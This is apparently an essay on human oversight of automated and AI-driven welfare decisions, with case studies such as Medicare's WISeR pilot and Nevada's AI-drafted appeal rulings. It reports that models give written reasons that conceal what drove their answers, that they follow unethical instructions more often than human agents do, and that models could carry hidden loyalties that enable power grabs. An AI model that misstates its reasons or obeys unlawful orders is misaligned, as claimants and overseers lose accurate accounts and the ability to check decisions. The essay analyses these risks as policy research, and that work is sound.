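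The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies use artificial tasks, whereas the Allegheny screeners were deciding about real children. This gap in the evidence affects all these comparisons.

### Does a human check excuse a bad system?

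In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some want officials to keep their discretion, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. He argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what any of these policies ask. The policies therefore do harm, because the promise of a human check lets a government use a faulty algorithm that the public would otherwise reject.

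One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider a defendant's risk score when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. Green thinks this made no sense. If the scores weren't good enough to rely on, a warning wouldn't improve them, and if they weren't supposed to affect the sentence, judges had no reason to see them.

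In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms," Ben Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that it suits the decision and that the planned human checks work. The public would then have to approve that justification. If an algorithm needs constant overrides, the agency should fix it or stop using it.

This argument is strongest when the fault is in the rule. The government should never have adopted Robodebt's averaging, so reviewers should not have had to correct it one case at a time. But advance approval wouldn't necessarily have caught the Allegheny fault, which arose when the live system fetched its data. Any system can develop faults like that after approval, and trained staff with time and their own source of information can catch some of them. This is compatible with Green's demand for evidence, because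 an agency could test its reviewers on realistic errors before it promises the public that they will find them.

### What a real review costs

Suppose an agency makes 1,000,000 decisions a year and wants a person to spend 10 minutes reviewing each. The reviews would take about 167,000 hours. A full-time reviewer works 1,650 hours a year (7.5 hours a day for 220 days), so the agency would need about 100 reviewers. At $50 an hour, they would cost $8.3 million a year. If 3 per cent of the decisions are wrong and the reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors, the agency would pay about $460 for each error it corrects, which is cheap if the error would have cost someone a year's benefits.

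| Time per decision | Full-time reviewers | Decisions each reviews in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 101 | 45 |
| 4 minutes | 40 | 112 |
| 1 minute | 10 | 450 |
| 30 seconds | 5 | 900 |

A manager who cuts review time to 30 seconds per decision saves 95 per cent of the cost and can still truthfully say that a person approves every decision. But a reviewer with 900 decisions a day only has time to read the result and click "approve", without opening the evidence. Overriding takes longer because she has to explain why. If the explanation takes five minutes, each override uses up the time she has for ten other cases.

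Attorneys at the Los Angeles court that handles default judgments get about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in a file that averages 55 pages, which is too little time to read it carefully. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that it should have refused 4 per cent of them, reduced the amount in 10 per cent and required corrections in 32 per cent. Their research assistants took 14.1 minutes a case. The audit doesn't prove that lack of time caused the court's errors.

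Reviewers may also spend more time than the agency planned. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing the results, which is a thorough way to find errors but saves no work. The participants later proposed concentrating on the tests where a mistake was likely or would matter most, such as those the AI had given a failing grade.

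A benefits agency could do the same. If 200,000 of its million decisions refuse or reduce a benefit, a staff of about 20 could spend 10 minutes reviewing each one. This takes four times as much staff time as glancing at every decision for 30 seconds, but the people who stand to lose money would get a real review. Auditors could check a random sample of the rest for overpayments.

### Who gets the blame

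In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studies several high-profile accidents and their media coverage, and argues that the person closest to an automated system can be blamed for what it did despite having little control over it. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for these cases. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. A reviewer who has 30 seconds per case could easily end up in this position, because her name is on every approval even though somebody else set the time limit.

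Green thinks human oversight policies move responsibility from agency leaders and vendors to front-line staff. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that assessed job seekers, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it. The agency could then credit the software for good results and blame the caseworker for bad ones. Australian officials similarly attributed poor aged care results to what assessors had entered.

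Green's argument doesn't establish that voters blame politicians less when software makes the decision. Politicians faced consequences in the largest scandals. The Dutch cabinet resigned, and a royal commission condemned Morrison's conduct over Robodebt. But these were exceptional cases that took years to come out, and voters may react differently to an ordinary mistake. Researchers could test this by describing the same wrongful benefit cut to two groups of voters, telling one that an official made the decision and the other that software did, and asking both how much they blame the minister.

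Delegating to a machine may also change what people are willing to ask for. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people instruct machines to do tasks that rewarded cheating. Participants requested more cheating when they set a general goal or chose the examples the machine learned from than when they had to tell it exactly what to do. This happened whether or not they had chosen to delegate.

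Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions for language models and for human agents. The models were far more likely than the human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions for the task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

The participants in the experiment were cheating for their own gain, so the results may not carry over to ministers and benefit systems. Still, a minister can tell a department to "reduce overpayments" without asking anyone to accuse innocent people. If caseworkers have to carry out the policy, some may refuse or complain. A department that replaces them with software loses that check, and a reviewer who can't override the software doesn't restore it.

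### Preventing overrides from becoming favours

An official who can override the software's result can do so to favour a relative or in return for a bribe. Even honest officials decide similar cases differently. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, use the phrase "benefits roulette" for programmes where the outcome may depend more on who decides the case than on its facts.

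Research on American judges shows both the danger and the value of overrides. Green cites research from several places in which judges often detained people whom an algorithm recommended releasing, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, also reports frequent overrides and signs of racial bias. But it cites a study in which some judges made better decisions than the algorithm, so banning overrides would prevent good decisions as well as biased ones.

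A better approach is to make overrides visible. Officials should record a reason for each one, and the agency should publish how often each office overrides and for which groups of claimants. It should also assign cases to reviewers at random, so that an applicant can't choose a friend and differences between reviewers are easier to interpret. Suppose an office reverses 8 per cent of refusals in the mayor's home district and 2 per cent elsewhere. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as bad address data in that district. To check, the agency could have someone from another office re-decide a sample of both sets of cases without knowing where the applicants live.

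Override rates alone don't show whether reviewers are doing a good job. Suppose the software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 30 wrong. A perfect reviewer reverses those 30, while a careless one who reverses 30 at random corrects one error on average and creates 29 new ones, leaving 58. Both have an override rate of 3 per cent. The agency could mix test cases with known errors into the reviewers' work and count how many each reviewer catches, as long as the test cases don't affect real claimants.

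Software can also reduce differences between officials while leaving the decision to them. Magesh and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Colorado in which a language model drafted follow-up questions for staff who decide unemployment claims. The staff liked the model, but their questions were no better and took no less time than those of a control group working without it. The drafts may have made officials' work more alike, which would be useful if the drafts were good, but officials might all omit anything important that the drafts left out.

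### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties, like the Act's right to an explanation, probably won't apply to benefit decisions before December 2027 or cover software that only applies rules written by people.

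Article 14 gives overseers the power to replace a result or suspend the system, but not to change the rule. It also sets no minimum time for a review, so an agency could give an overseer a working stop button but assign them 900 cases a day. Regulators and courts would decide whether that counted as effective oversight.

Courts may find it hard to judge whether a human overseer was biased toward the software's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proving this requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, which is difficult when the provider of a hiring system and the employer using it disagree about what is fair. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only viable way to prove automation bias for now. An agency that recorded how long its reviewers spent on each case and how many planted errors they caught would give a court better evidence.

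## What changes when the administrator is an advanced AI

Most of the software in the earlier cases applied a formula, matched records or added up points. A language model can also read a doctor's letter, weigh it against other evidence and write the decision. An AI administrator would gather the evidence, apply the rules, decide cases and give reasons with little human involvement. American agencies have not gone that far, but several now let AI do part of this work and have a person sign the result.

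### Where agencies use AI and who signs

In January 2026 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or disabled, started a pilot called WISeR in six states. Before Medicare pays for any of 13 treatments there, such as a steroid injection for back pain, a private company uses AI to help review the request. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal opinion from GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, says that a licensed clinician at the company makes any final refusal. A contractor that handles Medicare's payments then formally rejects the claim, but it has to follow the company's decision. GAO concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies.

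The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves on requests that don't lead to a paid claim. They lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, believes the companies have no reason to refuse valid requests, because CMS monitors refusals and can cut a company's pay or remove it from the pilot. But the digital rights group EFF, which sued for the programme's records, found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent.

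Suppose a company earns $100 for every refusal that stands. If it refuses only the 800 requests that should be refused, it earns $80,000. If it also refuses 200 valid requests, loses 20 of them on appeal and has its pay cut by 10 per cent, it earns 980 × $90, or $88,200. The pay cut doesn't make wrongful refusals unprofitable, so the threat of removal has to be the main deterrent.

Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them refused more than it approved. The refusals may have been justified, since Medicare chose treatments it considered prone to fraud or misuse. The evidence of delay is clearer. In an April survey, hospitals in Washington state said that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks to get approved. Much of the delay had little to do with AI's judgement. One company had 459 decided or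 pending cases without a decision letter, and another planned to approve every request automatically because its software wasn't ready.

Nevada uses AI in appeals over unemployment benefits. A referee still holds the hearing, but a Google tool then reads the evidence, checks the law and drafts a ruling for the referee to sign, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in the same publication, says that the state has since introduced the tool and that claimants can't opt out. The contract required the tool to make decisions that state workers judged correct nine times out of ten. In tests, it sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents, but the department says it has fixed these problems.

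Nevada's AI tool drafts a ruling in five minutes, and checking the draft takes another 10 to 30. Without the tool, a ruling takes between 10 minutes and several hours, so Nevada can save time only on the longer cases. Okemwa reports in *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* that Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services said the tool saves time only "if the review is very cursory". Shah's view is too pessimistic for rulings that used to take three hours, but those rulings also need the most careful checking.

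Michigan, whose earlier software treated a failure to respond as fraud, now uses Google's AI platform to read food aid cases (Daily Press, *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026)). States have a financial reason to try such tools. Maryland could have to pay up to $240 million a year towards food aid because its payment error rate was 13.64 per cent (Southern Maryland Chronicle, *State eyes AI for benefits efficiency* (2026)).

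### What a language model does better than a formula

Many objections to automated benefits are about rigid rules, and those objections are weaker against a language model. It could read the assessor's notes that Australia's aged care algorithm ignores, or a letter from the South African mother whose earnings went into her daughter's account. It can also at least try to apply laws that tell officials to weigh several interests, which Bovens and Zouridis thought would resist automation.

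An advanced AI can also explain a decision in the claimant's own language and answer her questions at any hour. APHSA's *AI Powered SNAP Modernization* (2025) reports that some participants in a focus group on American food aid thought chatbots could offer more dignified service than staff do, while others distrusted the technology because they distrusted the government. Claimants can use AI too. *How should AI agents help people manage benefits*, by Propel, a company that makes software for people on benefits, describes AI agents that fill in forms and complete applications. If these agents also wrote appeals, many people who now accept a wrong refusal might challenge it.

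The largest gain may come from rechecking old decisions. When a tribunal rejected Robodebt's income averaging in one person's case, the department cancelled only that person's debt. An AI could reread every file that involved the same rule. At a hypothetical 20 cents a file, rereading a million files would cost $200,000, whereas 100 people would need a year to review them at 10 minutes each. The agency could no longer cite a lack of staff as a reason not to check, but it could still choose not to.

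The same flexibility brings discretion back into decisions. In a document published by NASCIO (2025), an association of state technology officials, Nevada says its tool helps apply the law more consistently. But a model that weighs letters can also respond to how well they are written, so two people with the same illness might get different answers because one had help from a lawyer. A caseworker can make that mistake too, but a supervisor can ask her about it and review her other decisions.

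### Reasons that don't explain the result

A language model produces its reasons the same way it produces its answer, by generating text. The reasons may describe what led to the answer, or they may only be a plausible justification for it. Researchers can test this by changing one thing in the question and checking whether the stated reasons mention it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that models screening job applicants favoured Black over white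 applicants and women over men when given realistic details about the employer. Interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, and the models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias.

These results don't measure how often the newer, much stronger models now available to agencies give misleading reasons. Hints and job applications also differ from benefit claims. Still, the hiring test resembles an eligibility decision closely enough that an agency should run a similar test before it relies on a model's explanations.

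A misleading reason can ruin an appeal. Suppose a model refuses a man's claim because he lives in a district where past claims often failed, but its letter gives a missing payslip as the reason. He sends the payslip, and the model refuses him again, giving another plausible reason. He would have been better off with no reason, because he might then have asked for his whole file instead of wasting his appeal on the payslip.

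A model's stated reasons may be no more accurate than an official's, since officials also make up reasons after the fact, but the model's are easier to check if the agency keeps the right records. An auditor can run the same case through a model a thousand times, which she can't do with an official. She can change only an applicant's address and see whether he gets the benefit.

### One mistake in every office

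A single model, like the formulas in the earlier cases, can repeat one mistake in every claim. Because the mistake is uniform, it is easier to find and correct once somebody knows about it, but until then claimants can't compare their refusal with a neighbour's approval.

Mistakes are harder to correct when the model that made the decision also hears the appeal. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 30,000 people and they all appeal. A separate reviewer who misses 10 per cent of errors, whatever their cause, would leave 3,000 people refused. The original model might repeat its mistake in 80 per cent of the cases, which would leave 24,000 refused.

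If an appeal body uses a second model to review an AI administrator's decisions, buying that model from another company helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The overlap was large among the most accurate models, even when different companies had built them. The appeal body therefore needs people with their own access to the evidence as well as a different model.

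Errors can also enter through the evidence. Nevada's tool looks up previous appeals as well as the law, as Gizmodo's *Google’s AI will help decide whether unemployed workers get benefits* explains. If the state adds new rulings to that collection, a mistaken ruling signed by a referee could serve as a precedent in later appeals. Disability claims depend on medical notes, which doctors increasingly use AI to write. In April 2026 the US Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, sponsored a workshop at the National Academies (2026) on how AI affects the reliability of medical records. A model that assesses a claim from a note written by a similar model may not detect what the note leaves out.

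### Rules that nobody enacted

Suppose the law grants a disability benefit to anyone who cannot sustain regular work, and a department tells its model to "give little weight to symptoms that no specialist has confirmed". Someone who has to wait a year to see a specialist will now probably be refused the benefit, although parliament never required a specialist's opinion.

Departments have always given their staff guidance on how to decide claims. But staff read guidance differently, make exceptions and complain about it, while a model can apply a new instruction to every claim within minutes. Part of the rule a model applies may not be written down. The vendor's training affects how much weight the model gives to a patient's own account of her pain, and an update can change that without anyone in the department choosing it.

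*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that rules a private company writes for its model lack public authorship, even if the company writes them carefully and the model works well. People also want to know what right someone had to set the rules they live under. Abiri proposes putting important rules under recognised public institutions, with a public rulebook and a record of changes. Good results should count for more than Abiri's argument suggests when someone's rent depends on them, but a government can require both good results and public authorship.

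WISeR shows how a large change can take effect without first going to Congress. The health department described its notice about the pilot as guidance and didn't formally submit it to Congress. GAO ruled in May 2026 that the notice was a rule, partly because it changed who decides, so Congress should have received it before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a proposal to repeal the pilot. Congress could debate the notice, but the algorithms are proprietary, and each company runs its own. CMS and a representative of one company, Humata, declined to disclose the details of how Humata's algorithm works, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics*. Patients in different states could therefore get different answers about the same injection without knowing why.

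Public statements about AI can change quietly too. *Department of Social Services*, a page on the APS AI Tracker website, recorded three substantive changes to that department's AI statement in less than a year. The site uses a language model to compare versions of Australian agencies' statements. In February 2026 the department added a promise that a person would check all AI outputs and dropped a promise to try to protect the public from negative impacts. Outsiders could see these changes only because someone had saved the old version.

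### Officials who can refuse

A minister who wants to cut off people's benefits unlawfully needs officials to do it. Those officials can refuse, work slowly, ask for the order in writing or call a journalist. A model won't do any of these unless somebody builds it to. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, language models carried out fully unethical instructions far more often than human agents did.

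This protection has a mixed record in the earlier cases. Officials who warned that Robodebt was unlawful failed to stop it, though their emails later helped inquiries establish who had known. Officials can also resist for corrupt reasons, as local officials in Andhra Pradesh did when they turned politicians against the smartcards. Replacing officials with an AI removes both principled and corrupt resistance.

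Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators have needed soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders. If AI can do this work, a small group may no longer need many people's cooperation. They worry especially about AI systems loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties that a developer builds into a model, and leaders who keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

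A benefits agency can't stage a coup, but a government could use the agency to punish a region that votes against it. But millions of people would notice if their payments stopped, and courts and newspapers don't work for the agency. Human staff might not refuse to do it, since bureaucracies have obeyed terrible orders before. The argument that AI makes such abuse easier is more convincing when the abuse is less visible. An instruction to ask for one more document in opposition districts would delay payments there, and each delay would look like ordinary caution. Hundreds of human staff would have to receive that instruction, whereas perhaps three people would know about it if a model processed the claims.

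Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose power to AI without anyone plotting to take it. States have served people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight, they argue. If AI takes over these roles, governments will have less reason to listen to people, who will also find it harder to steer institutions they no longer staff. Each step towards this could make sense as a way to save money.

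Governments already support pensioners and severely disabled people who do no paid work, because those people and their relatives vote, have legal rights and have other people's sympathy. This is awkward for Kulveit and colleagues' theory, since dependence on labour can't fully explain why governments support people. But the treatment of disabled claimants in Idaho and Arkansas shows that those protections can do little for someone without a lawyer, and the lawyers, judges and officials who enforced them were people. Kulveit and colleagues are probably right that losing human staff would weaken claimants' position, but elections and courts could still give claimants much of their current protection if people keep control of those institutions.

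*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI agents, especially for government, that refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. It warns against "AI henchmen" that are loyal but indifferent to the law. Under its proposal, AI agents would have legal duties without necessarily having rights.

This proposal would have helped in some of the earlier cases. A model that compared its instructions with Australia's amended law might have refused to cancel unemployment benefits automatically. It might also have objected to Robodebt, but the department would have told it that no new legislation was necessary, and someone would have had to settle the disagreement. The proposal would have done little good in the Netherlands while the courts upheld the all-or-nothing rule. A model with the power to refuse could also misread a statute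 and wrongly block a democratic government. It would be safer for the model to pause the harmful action, keep existing payments going and send the question to a court or an independent lawyer.

### Six requirements

These problems require safeguards beyond a good appeals process and regular audits. No one has properly tested any of the six below with an AI administrator.

| Requirement | What it makes possible | Evidence so far |
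|---|---|---|
| Published instructions, with every version dated | A claimant can read the rule that applied on the day of her decision | Idaho had to disclose its budget formula; **untested** for a language model's instructions |
| A named official for each rule | Somebody has to defend the rule or withdraw it | **Untested** for individual instructions |
| Logs that allow a rerun | A reviewer can find out what changed the result | Researchers recalculated faulty risk scores in Allegheny County; **untested** for language models in benefit appeals |
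| An appeal body with different models and people | Reviewers can catch errors that the first model would repeat | **Untested** as a combination |
| Shared authority over instructions and shutdown | No minister or vendor can change the rules alone | **Untested** |
| Staff who can run the service without the AI | The agency can afford to switch it off | **Partly tested**, in outages |

Publishing all the instructions could help people cheat. The department could withhold a few that concern fraud detection, as long as the appeal body and auditors can read them. It should publish anything that determines who qualifies.

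A useful log contains the evidence, the instructions, the exact model version, its settings and its output. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a reviewer has to run a case many times and count how often each answer appears. The contract must therefore also require the vendor to keep old models available. Keeping these logs creates a large store of medical records that needs protection, but without them nobody can measure errors. FedScoop reported that the US veterans' department gave clinical staff AI chat tools without proper governance, and that its inspector general found this limited the department's ability to monitor errors.

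Under shared authority, a department could write each instruction and an independent body could approve it. Either could suspend refusals, but both would have to agree to restart them. Waiting for approval would delay urgent repairs, so a repair could take effect immediately and expire after 30 days unless the independent body approved it. The vendor should need the same approval before it updates the model.

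Keeping trained staff costs money. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year and each takes a person an hour. Deciding a random 5 per cent by hand would take about 30 full-time staff and let auditors constantly compare human decisions with the AI's. Deciding all of them by hand would take about 600. In an emergency, the 30 could handle only urgent new claims while the agency kept existing payments going.

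Britain had such an emergency on 27 November 2026, when a cyber-attack took parts of its benefits department's systems offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI had enabled the attack (Bot Mutiny, *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says*, 2026). Three days later, claimants still couldn't make new claims online. The department said regular payments were continuing, though some people reported missing or late money. It moved 600 civil servants to the telephones (Bureau of AI, *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services*, 2026). Answering calls is easier than deciding claims, which requires staff who know the rules. The lawyer Kevin De Liban said nobody on Arkansas's staff could explain how the state's home care algorithm worked until it had been in use for more than a year and a half (Axios, *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026).

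Job cuts make this requirement harder to meet. In New Zealand, the Public Service Association's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) warns that the welfare ministry is automating more decisions while losing the staff who could monitor them. The association is a union with an interest in protecting jobs, but its concern is reasonable.

### One refused disability claim

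Suppose a warehouse worker with multiple sclerosis applies for a disability benefit of $900 a month. Her exhaustion comes and goes, and she has waited eight months to see a specialist. An AI administrator refuses her application. The *Phase One Report* (2025) by the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology and Disability Benefits, a US expert group, recommends prioritising human decisions in disability cases. Under that recommendation, the AI would not have decided alone.

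The refusal letter says that she can sit for six hours a day and could therefore do office work. It also says that the model used version 14 of the instructions, with a link to the full text and a list of changes. A free AI adviser helps her compare it with version 13. The new version contains the sentence about giving little weight to symptoms that no specialist has confirmed. She appeals on 20 March and sends a symptom diary and a letter from her former supervisor.

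A doctor and a lawyer on the appeal body read her evidence before they see the first decision. A different company's model lists passages in the file that support or weaken her claim. Both reviewers conclude that she can't work regularly, because she can't get out of bed two or three days a week.

Then they investigate the original refusal by running the logged case 100 times. The model refuses the claim 96 times. When they change the record to show that she can sit for only two hours, it still refuses 94 times, so the reason in the letter made almost no difference. When they remove the sentence about specialists, it refuses only 11 times. On 17 April they approve her claim and order the department to pay her from the date she applied.

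The published instructions include the name of the official responsible for that sentence. She says she added it in January to reduce false claims and hadn't known how long people waited for specialists. The appeal body finds that the sentence conflicts with the law. The independent body suspends all refusals under version 14, while approvals and payments continue. It and the department agree on a corrected version.

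The department has refused 8,000 people under version 14. It reruns their cases without the sentence, and the result changes in 1,500 of them. Staff review all 1,500, plus a random 500 of the other 6,500 in case the model has made other mistakes. They approve 1,100 people from the first group and find 10 wrong refusals in the sample, which suggests about 130 among the 6,500. The department pays the 1,110 people what it owes them without waiting for appeals, and starts reviewing the remaining 6,000 files by hand.
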